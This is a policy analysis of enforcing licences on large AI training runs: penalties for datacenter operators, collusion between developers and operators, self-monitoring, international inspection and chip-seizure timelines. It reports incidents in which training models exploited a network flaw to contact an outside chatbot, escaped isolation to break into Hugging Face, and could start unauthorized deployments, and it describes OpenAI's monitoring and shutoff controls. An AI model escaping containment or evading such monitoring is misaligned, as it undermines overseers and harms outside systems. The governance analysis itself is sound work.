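The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much harsher. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The news site MeriTalk says this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. The penalties also cover attempts to get around the bill's bans and pauses. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

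That bill might apply to operators. It forbids possessing or funding a prohibited system, and a prosecutor could argue that an operator possesses a model stored on its servers. The operator would reply that the customer controls the model and that the operator can't read the files. If a court sided with the prosecutor, an operator that muted two weeks of alarms could face serious liability, because ignoring an obvious risk is close to the usual meaning of recklessness.

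A court might dissolve a small developer, but dissolving Amazon or Microsoft would disrupt hospitals, banks and government agencies that use their other services. Executives who know that a court would hesitate to do this have less reason to fear the penalty. Prison for the responsible managers is a more believable threat, and it would not disrupt those services.

California's SB 53 has relatively mild penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own risk framework. Large developers have over $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not penalize training a large model or make datacenter operators responsible for their customers' runs.

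In the EU, the maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations by providers of general-purpose models is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion, enough to matter in the calculation above. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* defines a "provider" as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, so a company that only rents out chips doesn't qualify.

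American export law comes closer to penalizing operators, because it now covers some of the computing they provide to Chinese-owned companies. Wilful violations can bring 20 years in prison. The civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction, so it can rise with the size of the rental contract.

| Law or bill | Heaviest penalties | Conduct | Does it reach operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | 10 years; $1 million a day | Deploying a prohibited model; breaking other duties | Yes, for reporting and foreign-customer checks |
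| S. 2938 (bill) | At least $1 million a day | Breaking developers' duties | Not as operators |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 20 years; dissolution | Violating or circumventing the bans and pauses | Possibly, through possession or funding |
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Failures in reporting or in following the risk framework | Not as operators |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Breaking model providers' duties | Not as operators |
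| US export controls (in force) | 20 years; twice the transaction's value | Unlicensed exports and transfers | Yes, for some foreign customers |

A law requiring prior approval for training runs would need to create its own offence for datacenter operators. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that US law did not explicitly require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse. They recommended giving the government powers to make providers halt runs, along with a process for appeals and corrective action.

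### Refusing lawful customers

Operators can avoid penalties by turning away anyone who looks risky. Suppose a university wants to train a model with 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $11,000 in chip rental, and the operator expects to make $2,200 in profit. If the operator is strictly liable and its expected fine for an illegal run is $30 million, it loses money on average whenever the chance that the job is illegal exceeds about one in 14,000. It can't be that sure about a customer it has just met. With the $556 million run, the same operator would make money even if it knew the job was illegal.

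A flat fine gives datacenter operators a reason to refuse small jobs from universities and accept large ones from the customers it is most important to stop. Tying the fine to the size of the job, as export law ties fines to the value of the transaction, would reduce this problem.

The worry is realistic, because banks have dropped whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice they call "de-risking." In 2013, the year after HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures to stop money laundering, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies. One was Dahabshiil, which Somali families relied on to receive money from relatives abroad. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

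Fear of penalties played a part in banks' decisions, but the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor. The university's case is similar, because an operator has little reason to spend $5,000 investigating a customer worth $2,200. Researchers from abroad and startups with complicated ownership would probably have similar trouble.

Refusal would also do more damage under a licensing regime than in banking. Someone without a bank account can still use cash, at great inconvenience, but a developer that no licensed facility will accept can't legally use a covered cluster at all. Private companies would then decide who may train, without the procedures that apply to a public authority. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article about firms that police other firms, warns that poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

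An operator that refuses a customer with a valid permit should have to give written reasons, and the customer should be able to appeal to the supervising authority. If several operators refuse, the authority could offer space in a public facility. The state has already approved the run, so it should bear some of the cost of finding somewhere to carry it out.

### Safe harbours, licence suspension and insurance

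A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows specified steps. To qualify, the operator would have to verify the customer and permit, keep accurate readings, investigate alarms, report suspicions promptly and stop the job when it reached its approved total. If the operator did all this and the customer still deceived it, only the customer would be liable. The university's $11,000 job would then be worth accepting again, provided the steps cost little for small jobs.

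Operators may complete the steps without caring whether they work. American banks, money-transfer companies, casinos and other financial institutions have a safe harbour from lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file. They filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, too many for investigators to read closely. An authority that protected operators for every report would have a similar problem, especially if their classifiers had high false alarm rates. It could instead require operators to explain briefly what they had checked before reporting. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks on providers, and inspectors could use these to start test runs and see whether anyone noticed.

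Suspending an operator's licence costs a larger business more. A facility with 10,000 H100s earns at most $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, so closing it for 60 days would cost it about $29 million in revenue. A facility with 100,000 would lose $288 million. But closure would also cut off innocent customers, including hospitals and companies using finished models, so the authority should usually suspend only the right to host new training jobs. That costs the operator less, but regulators are more likely to impose it because it doesn't shut down a hospital's software.

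Insurance can cover liabilities that an operator is too small to pay. American nuclear plants must carry $500 million of cover for each site, and an authority could require a smaller policy or a cash bond before licensing a datacenter. Insurers would have reason to inspect operators' monitoring and charge careless operators more, but they would struggle to set prices because no illegal run has ever led to a claim. Insurance also weakens deterrence by moving the cost of a fine to someone else, so it should cover honest mistakes and exclude operators that helped with an illegal run or chose to ignore it. A bond works better for those operators because they lose their own money.

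## Collusion, and developers who run their own datacenters

Liability gives a datacenter operator a reason to refuse an illegal training run, but the developer can offer the operator a share of the profits to keep quiet. If the developer owns the datacenter, there is no separate operator to persuade.

### Three kinds of operator

An independent cloud rents chips to many customers and can afford to lose any one of them. CoreWeave, an American company that specializes in AI computing, roughly fits this description. It advertises software that continuously checks customers' chips and network links, including those of a large AI lab training frontier models. The software treats a sudden change in how long the chips take to exchange results as a warning sign, so CoreWeave can already see part of the timing of training. But the company is not fully independent, since its March 2025 prospectus attributed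 62% of the previous year's revenue to Microsoft. That month, OpenAI also agreed to take $350 million of CoreWeave's shares alongside an $11.9 billion contract.

A tied cloud depends on one developer through an investment or a dominant contract. Amazon runs the New Carlisle site for Anthropic, and by the end of 2024 it had agreed to invest $8 billion in the company. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI train mostly on chips that belong to other companies, often their investors.

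An integrated developer operates the datacenters where it trains its models. Google trains its Gemini models this way, as Meta and xAI do theirs. Google also designs its own AI chips and owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. It rents chips to other developers, including Anthropic, so one building can run both Google's jobs and its customers'. A licence would therefore have to set rules for each job instead of putting the whole company in one category.

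Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape a provider's duties by calling its computing internal or failing to list itself as a customer. If a licensing law applied this rule, Google's training team would need a permit, a booking and a running FLOP total, like any outside customer. Inspectors could read these records, but they would still be kept by employees of the company that wanted the run.

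### When a secret deal pays

Jean Tirole set out the standard economic model of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal can't see what an agent is doing, so it hires a supervisor who sometimes can. The supervisor can hide evidence against the agent but can't forge it, and the agent may pay the supervisor to stay silent. Here the supervising authority is the principal, the operator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

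In its simplest form, a secret deal is possible when:

> developer's gain > chance of detection × (developer's penalty + operator's penalty)

The chance of detection is the chance that the authority finds out even though the operator says nothing.

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million from an illegal run after paying for the chips. The authority has a 20% chance of discovering the run and would fine the developer and the datacenter operator $60 million each, so each expects to lose $12 million in fines. The operator therefore needs at least $12 million to stay silent, and the developer can pay up to $28 million without expecting to lose money. Any payment between those amounts benefits both.

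The authority can prevent the deal by raising the fines or the chance of detection. It could also pay the operator for evidence, an approach based on Tirole's model. If the operator takes the largest possible bribe, it expects to keep $16 million after the fine, so a reward above $16 million makes reporting more attractive. The authority should pay only after confirming the violation, because real operators, unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, might invent evidence.

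Hiding a bribe also costs money. If disguising the payment uses up 30% of it, the operator receives at most $19.6 million, or $7.6 million after subtracting the expected fine. This cuts the reward needed to outweigh the bribe by more than half.

A cloud provider tied to the developer has less trouble with this because the developer can pay it through a generous contract renewal. The payment can also be smaller if the provider owns shares in the developer. An operator with a 30% stake gets $8.4 million of the developer's expected $28 million net gain, so it needs only another $3.6 million to cover its own expected fine of $12 million.

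Dependence on one customer can even make a bribe unnecessary. Suppose the operator earns $200 million a year in profit and faces an expected fine of $12 million for not reporting a customer. A customer responsible for 60% of its business brings in $120 million of that profit, and reporting that customer would probably end the relationship, so the operator would rather risk the fine. It would report a customer worth 5% of its business, because losing that customer would cost only $10 million.

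If one company is both the operator and the developer, it does not need to bribe anyone, and there is no second company to report the violation. A reward for evidence would pay the company to confess to its own offence. The authority might also impose one fine instead of two, which would make the violation cheaper.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Total fines | Expected fines | Does a $40 million gain exceed them? |
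|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 20% | $120 million | $24 million | Yes, by $16 million |
| Two companies, better detection | 35% | $120 million | $42 million | No |
| Two companies, higher fines | 20% | $220 million | $44 million | No |
| One company, fined in both roles | 20% | $120 million | $24 million | Yes, by $16 million |
| One company, fined once | 20% | $60 million | $12 million | Yes, by $28 million |

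If the total fines are the same, a developer that runs its own datacenter faces the same expected loss as two colluding companies. But the developer doesn't need to make a deal, while the two companies have to find each other, agree on a price and trust each other afterwards, and their deal may fail at any of these points.

### Auditors, aircraft and a bank

The best evidence on monitors with conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, in which the regulator assigned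 each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

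The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A technician can also retest a chimney more easily than an inspector can reconstruct last month's computation. Even so, the arrangement before the experiment closely resembles the position of a cloud provider whose largest customer can take its business elsewhere.

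Boeing is a better comparison for developers who run their own datacenters. In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee counted about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

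The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting about MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority agreed.

TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 shows how an independent gatekeeper can fail. According to the US Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Managers had tightly limited compliance spending. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. The leader of one network deposited over $470 million and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than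 $57,000, about 12 cents per $1,000 deposited. The bank paid roughly $3 billion in penalties.

Tirole's condition treats the operator as a single decision-maker, but the gift cards bought the help of a few employees, who didn't expect to pay the bank's fine. A developer might similarly need the help of only one account manager. Higher corporate fines would not deter such employees unless the bank or datacenter supervised them more closely.

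### Controls inside OpenAI

AI developers already police some of their own training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes controls at three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, because it doesn't think training them to behave well is enough by itself.

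OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the shutoff operates in the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

People can take much longer to decide. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to the same account. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's cap.

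The system's stated scope is inference, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Pre-training isn't inference, so a company with this switch could still need another way to stop an oversized pre-training run.

OpenAI designed these controls mainly to catch dangerous behaviour by models. They could also expose an employee who started a job without permission, but they are much weaker against a decision by the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. All three bodies are part of the organization that benefits from the model.

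OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A public authority could use these documents when deciding whether to approve a run. If the company both writes and accepts them, they help its engineers work carefully but give everyone else only weak evidence that the run is safe.

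Monitoring also uses enough computing to tempt a company to cut it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing that was. Outsiders would therefore struggle to notice if coverage shrank, much as TD Bank's customers couldn't see which transactions the bank ignored.

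### What outsiders can verify

Someone has to go inside OpenAI to measure the 35 seconds and check whether every cluster is connected to the switch, because neither can be done by reading its documents. The research group METR examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

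OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July its models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

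OpenAI has agreed to a limited trial of embedded evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will spend four months inside the company studying whether models try to subvert control. They may publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on their work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, another research group has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests.

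The right to explain limits mattered almost immediately. By early December, Apollo's head of research was saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the narrower access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Before this dispute, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, had welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

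A company can limit what a voluntary inspection covers, and a licensing law would have to remove that power. The inspectors would also need a different assignment, because Apollo is studying models' behaviour and Transluce is studying tests, and either could do that well without learning how many FLOP a training run used.

### Possible remedies

**Separate ownership.** A government could forbid developers from owning licensed facilities. This would create a second company that could report a violation, but it would be very disruptive. Google would have to sell its AI datacenters, and might find it harder to design chips and models together. If the new owner got most of its revenue from Google, it would become a tied cloud.

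The law could therefore also limit how much business an operator gets from one developer. In the earlier example, the operator would risk an expected fine of $12 million to protect any customer that provides more than 6% of its $200 million profit. Under a 6% limit, each operator would need at least 17 customers, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Higher fines or better detection would allow a higher limit, making it more practical to separate operators from developers.

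The authority could follow Gujarat's example by charging every licensed facility a fee, using the common fund to hire monitors itself, and assigning them at random. A yearly fee of $10 per H100-equivalent would raise about $500 million from existing chips, enough for 2,000 monitors at $250,000 each. An H100 rented at $2 an hour can earn $17,520 a year, so the fee would hardly affect the price of computing.

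Random assignment would work less well with a few large companies than with hundreds of factories. Because five companies own most AI computing capacity, monitors would keep returning to the same ones and might hope to work there later. The authority would need to restrict monitors from taking those jobs, and it should have a different team repeat some of their checks, as the regulator did in Gujarat.

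The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Resident inspectors at a datacenter could count chips, supervise repairs, question staff and start unannounced test runs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions.

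Nuclear inspectors have missed serious problems despite working on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the commission had let the plant delay an inspection, partly to spare the owner the cost. An AI authority might similarly hesitate to halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so inspectors should have the power to stop a clear violation without asking headquarters.

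**Meters the operator can't alter.** Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and help inspectors compare them with the declared job. An enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. These devices would make the records of a developer that runs its own datacenter much more trustworthy, though some jobs could still be misclassified. But Scher and Thiergart say most verification methods still need years of research.

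Google poses another difficulty because it also designs chips. If it designed the meter too, it would be the developer, the datacenter operator and the maker of the meter. Another organization would have to build the meter or examine its design and manufacture, and inspectors would still have to look for chips without one.

**Rewards for whistleblowers.** A developer that runs its own datacenter has no outside operator to report it, but its employees can. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective because they can reveal many kinds of violation and have strong precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in successful cases above $1 million. At those rates, $120 million in fines would yield a reward of $12–36 million.

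Suppose 50 employees know about the illegal run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. Together with the inspectors' separate 20% chance of catching the run, this raises the probability of detection to 52% and the expected fines to $62 million, above the $40 million gain. If only five people know, the probability of detection is just 24% and the expected fines are $29 million. Rewards will therefore become less effective if AI agents let a company carry out large runs with fewer people.

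Employees' decisions also aren't independent, since punishing one employee can frighten the others. OpenAI fired three employees who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The employees also said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

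Whoever is right about the firings, an employee's ability to report to the authority shouldn't depend on whether a manager thinks they handled information properly. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers. A licensing law could let staff give the authority confidential records about training runs, while still punishing them for selling code or passing it to a rival.

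### The case for letting developers monitor themselves

A developer that runs its own datacenters can read the code, the training data and the model's written reasoning, while an independent cloud operator mostly sees chip-hours and network traffic. OpenAI's monitoring found the September network breach in minutes, but an outside operator might have seen only an ordinary training job. Keeping the code within one company also means there are fewer places to steal it from.

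Large integrated companies also have a lot to lose. A small developer might avoid paying a fine by leaving it with a subsidiary that has no assets, but Google has assets that a court can seize and a licence that the authority can suspend. Its managers may therefore take more care than those of a cloud operator that only collects rent from the model's developer.

These are good reasons to make developers responsible for the first check, but much less convincing reasons to leave out the second. Detailed knowledge helps a company catch a careless engineer or a misbehaving model, but it also helps the company disguise a run that its leaders want. Boeing knew the 737 MAX far better than the FAA did, and the grounding cost it around $20 billion. The risk of such losses didn't stop its staff from playing down MCAS, perhaps because they didn't expect a disaster.

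The authority can use the company's knowledge without relying on its honesty. OpenAI or Google could keep monitoring its own models in detail, while inspectors independently counted the chips, read the meters and compared chip-hours with permits. Inspectors could also interview employees without a manager present. These checks require less access to trade secrets than a full study of the models, so the company would have less excuse to refuse them.

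## How states could host licensed facilities under an agreement

Inspectors can enter a datacenter only if the host state, the country where it is located, lets them in. The host state controls the police, the border and the power grid, but the owner, customers and inspectors may all be foreign. For example, an American company might keep 100,000 H100s in a small European country and rent them to a French developer, with American and Chinese inspectors on site. If the developer started an illegal training run, France could prosecute its managers and the United States could fine the owner, but only the host state's police could enter the datacenter and switch off the chips.

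### What an agreement has to settle

The host and the other parties would have to agree on at least six matters before the chips arrived. The table shows one possible bargain.

| Matter | What the host owes the others | What it could ask for in return |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A current register of chips and sites | Secrecy about sensitive locations |
| Access | Visas and transport within hours | Escorts, and a say in who inspects |
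| Customs | Entry for inspectors' instruments; records of chips crossing the border | The right to examine the instruments |
| Data secrecy | No copying of customers' code, data or models | The same promise from inspectors |
| Jurisdiction | Prosecution of illegal runs on its territory | Evidence and arrests from the customer's home state |
| Shutdown | Switching off chips when the supervising authority orders it | Exceptions for hospitals and other essential users |

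Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Some cheap building sites, such as those near remote hydroelectric dams, might be too far away. Even at a site within the limit, a host could hold inspectors at the border for a week, so it should issue long-term visas in advance to everyone on an agreed list.

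Secrecy is a harder problem when the chips belong to armies and intelligence agencies, as some do. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also gives a host state a reason to call a suspicious datacenter a military one. Scher and colleagues add that other countries may find the unequal treatment unfair.

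The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its confidentiality rules in an annex that is as binding as the main text, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A datacenter agreement should also make its confidentiality rules binding in this way, since companies would have little reason to trust a promise that officials could later revise.

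MIRI's draft would make both France and the host responsible for preventing the French developer's illegal run, because it forbids each party to permit such runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. Its commentary on banned research gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and holds all three governments responsible. Without a rule like this, the governments could blame one another.

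A shutdown order could do the host the most damage. If the authority can't verify what chips are doing, MIRI's draft requires the chips to stay off until it can. A host whose hospitals relied on the same datacenter would want backup computing elsewhere before it agreed.

### Three designs

In MIRI's design, each party keeps its own facilities, but both the American and the Chinese inspector must approve each large run. The host's regulator has no comparable vote, so a Brazilian company training on chips in Brazil would need American and Chinese approval. The two countries also control the rules, since amendments take effect when the governing council agrees, and other parties can recommend changes but can't block them. Council members, however, pay the regular budget.

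Belfield would leave most supervision to the host state's own regulator. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write common standards, check that governments followed them and help countries use AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory system. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards.

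Belfield wants inspections to cover only the largest clusters and to protect trade secrets. Inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with remote monitoring. He expects progress to be slow, noting that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. He also thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate but would leave out the country whose restraint the United States would most want to verify.

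The export ban would punish a host state slowly. Belfield argues that states can't usefully stockpile chips because newer ones soon outclass them, but old chips can still be used to exceed a fixed cap on training compute. The ban would therefore work better against a host that gradually neglected its duties than against one that seized a datacenter.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international institution carry out all training above a threshold at one facility. They suggest setting the threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Governments would require cloud providers to prevent runs above the threshold anywhere else. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, which they favour for its technical expertise, its stability and its good relations with both the United States and China. Its computers would have no internet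 connection, and its researchers would work in separate compartments and accept limits on the jobs they could take afterwards.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as an alternative. The design would still require much the same monitoring of other countries as MIRI's agreement, because those countries would keep chips to run existing models.

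In an online discussion, a critic of the joint facility objected to exempting it from the cap. The critic argued that governments would adopt a cap because nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely, and that includes the staff of an international laboratory. If runs just above the cap are harmless, countries will want to do their own. If they might be dangerous, the laboratory could lose control of a model as easily as a company could.

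Hausenloy and colleagues' plan partly answers this. The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe and stop if it failed. But researchers don't yet have such proofs, so someone would have to be able to tell the facility that it had failed. A second, absolute limit on training compute would be a firmer safeguard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Tolga Bilge to reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all runs, including the laboratory's, above 2.5 × 10^25. The upper limit is slightly more than the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield gives for GPT-4. The critic's objection would still apply between the two limits, but the laboratory could not scale up indefinitely.

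### What smaller states would gain

MIRI's agreement would normally allow chip sales between parties but not to outsiders. A small state that joined could therefore keep buying chips and renting computing power. Belfield's agency would also help with training and infrastructure. The joint facility would share its results, starting with scientific advances like those from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. One version of the facility would let members use its chips remotely.

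These promises would be more useful if they included specific amounts. A host with 100,000 H100s on its territory could ask for 2% of their computing time for its universities, hospitals and companies, which equals 2,000 chips and is worth about $35 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The agreement should protect this allowance during disputes between the host and the owner's government, because a small state might have closed its own server rooms in exchange for it.

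Hosting is also dangerous, because MIRI's draft permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware used to develop superintelligence. A country with no AI company of its own could face such an attack because of what foreigners did with foreign chips. It would have good reason to demand a veto over customers, or at least the right to shut down a suspicious job itself.

### Taiwan

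Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could not easily sign an agreement alongside China, which claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept routine inspections and inspections of suspected sites.

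The nuclear arrangement leaves two problems. MIRI's draft requires a Chinese official to approve large runs in person, and Taiwan would probably refuse to admit an official with that power. International staff could inspect instead and send their findings to Beijing, since the draft already gives the United States and China everything its technical body learns. The draft also sets a presumption against selling chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, so negotiators would have to write an exception, preferably without deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

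### If a host seizes the chips

All three designs leave chips where some government could take them by force. Suppose the small European host expels the inspectors one night and seizes all 100,000 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, they perform about 10^20 FLOP per second:

> 10^24 ÷ 10^20 = 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours
>
> 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days

Diplomatic procedures can take days. MIRI's draft agreement gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the council orders an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Chemical weapons inspectors may wait longer for access. According to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government must get at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let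 it inside the site.

| Step | Time allowed | FLOP performed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors travel from the airport (MIRI) | 12 hours | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Host opens a suspected site (MIRI) | 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Host acknowledges a complaint (MIRI) | 36 hours | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Host explains itself (MIRI) | 5 days | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Chemical inspectors get inside, with minimum notice | 5 days | 4.3 × 10^25 |

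Other governments would probably have weeks to respond. The host could reach 10^24 FLOP in three hours, but dozens of existing models took more than that to train, and matching the largest runs so far would take about 58 days. The host would also need training code, data and engineers who can manage a job on 100,000 chips, which a small state may not have. However, a tenfold improvement in training methods would cut the 58 days to six.

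Large hosts are a much harder problem. A million H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours and match the compute of the largest training runs in under six days. The United States has many times that many chips and the engineers to use them, and other countries could not easily force it to stop.

Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government left the agreement. If ten hosts each held 10,000 of 100,000 chips, any one of them would need 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents. Divided equally among the 193 UN members, that would be about 260,000 each, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in four and a half days. Spreading chips out also creates more sites to inspect, while MIRI's draft calls for governments to combine their sites. Spreading makes sense for the largest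 training sites, but it can't remove the risk from the world's whole stock of chips.

**Disabling the chips.** The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. A less drastic option is to use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The renewal period then limits how much computation seized chips could perform. With daily licences, 100,000 seized H100s could perform at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and with monthly ones about 2.6 × 10^26. To keep them under MIRI's cap, the licences would have to expire in less than three hours, and a broken internet connection could then shut down a hospital's software. Whatever the renewal period, the licensing mechanism would have to resist tampering by engineers with physical access to the chip.

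*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely on verification likely to be more stable than rules that hardware enforces, if verification can address the risks. This is because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach, so it is harder for a cheater to build a large lead. The paper allows a possible exception where even a short violation could be decisive before others could react. One example might be a large host state breaking out of the agreement.

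Resident inspectors, who work on site, can report a seizure within minutes, but they can't stop soldiers from taking the facility. Their main value is that they force the host to act openly. To make use of the warning, governments should agree in advance that expelling inspectors is a breach that triggers specific responses, such as cutting off chip licences, without another council meeting.

If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up faster, which leaves less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their computing power doubles every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. The shorter that time is, the more monitoring the agreement requires.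 In this example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months, or nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan takes many of the inputs from a hypothetical scenario and assumes others, so the exact months aren't forecasts, but the general point is sound. At the same growth rate, the European host would have 400,000 H100-equivalents after a year and could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. MIRI's draft lets the council limit chip production for this reason.

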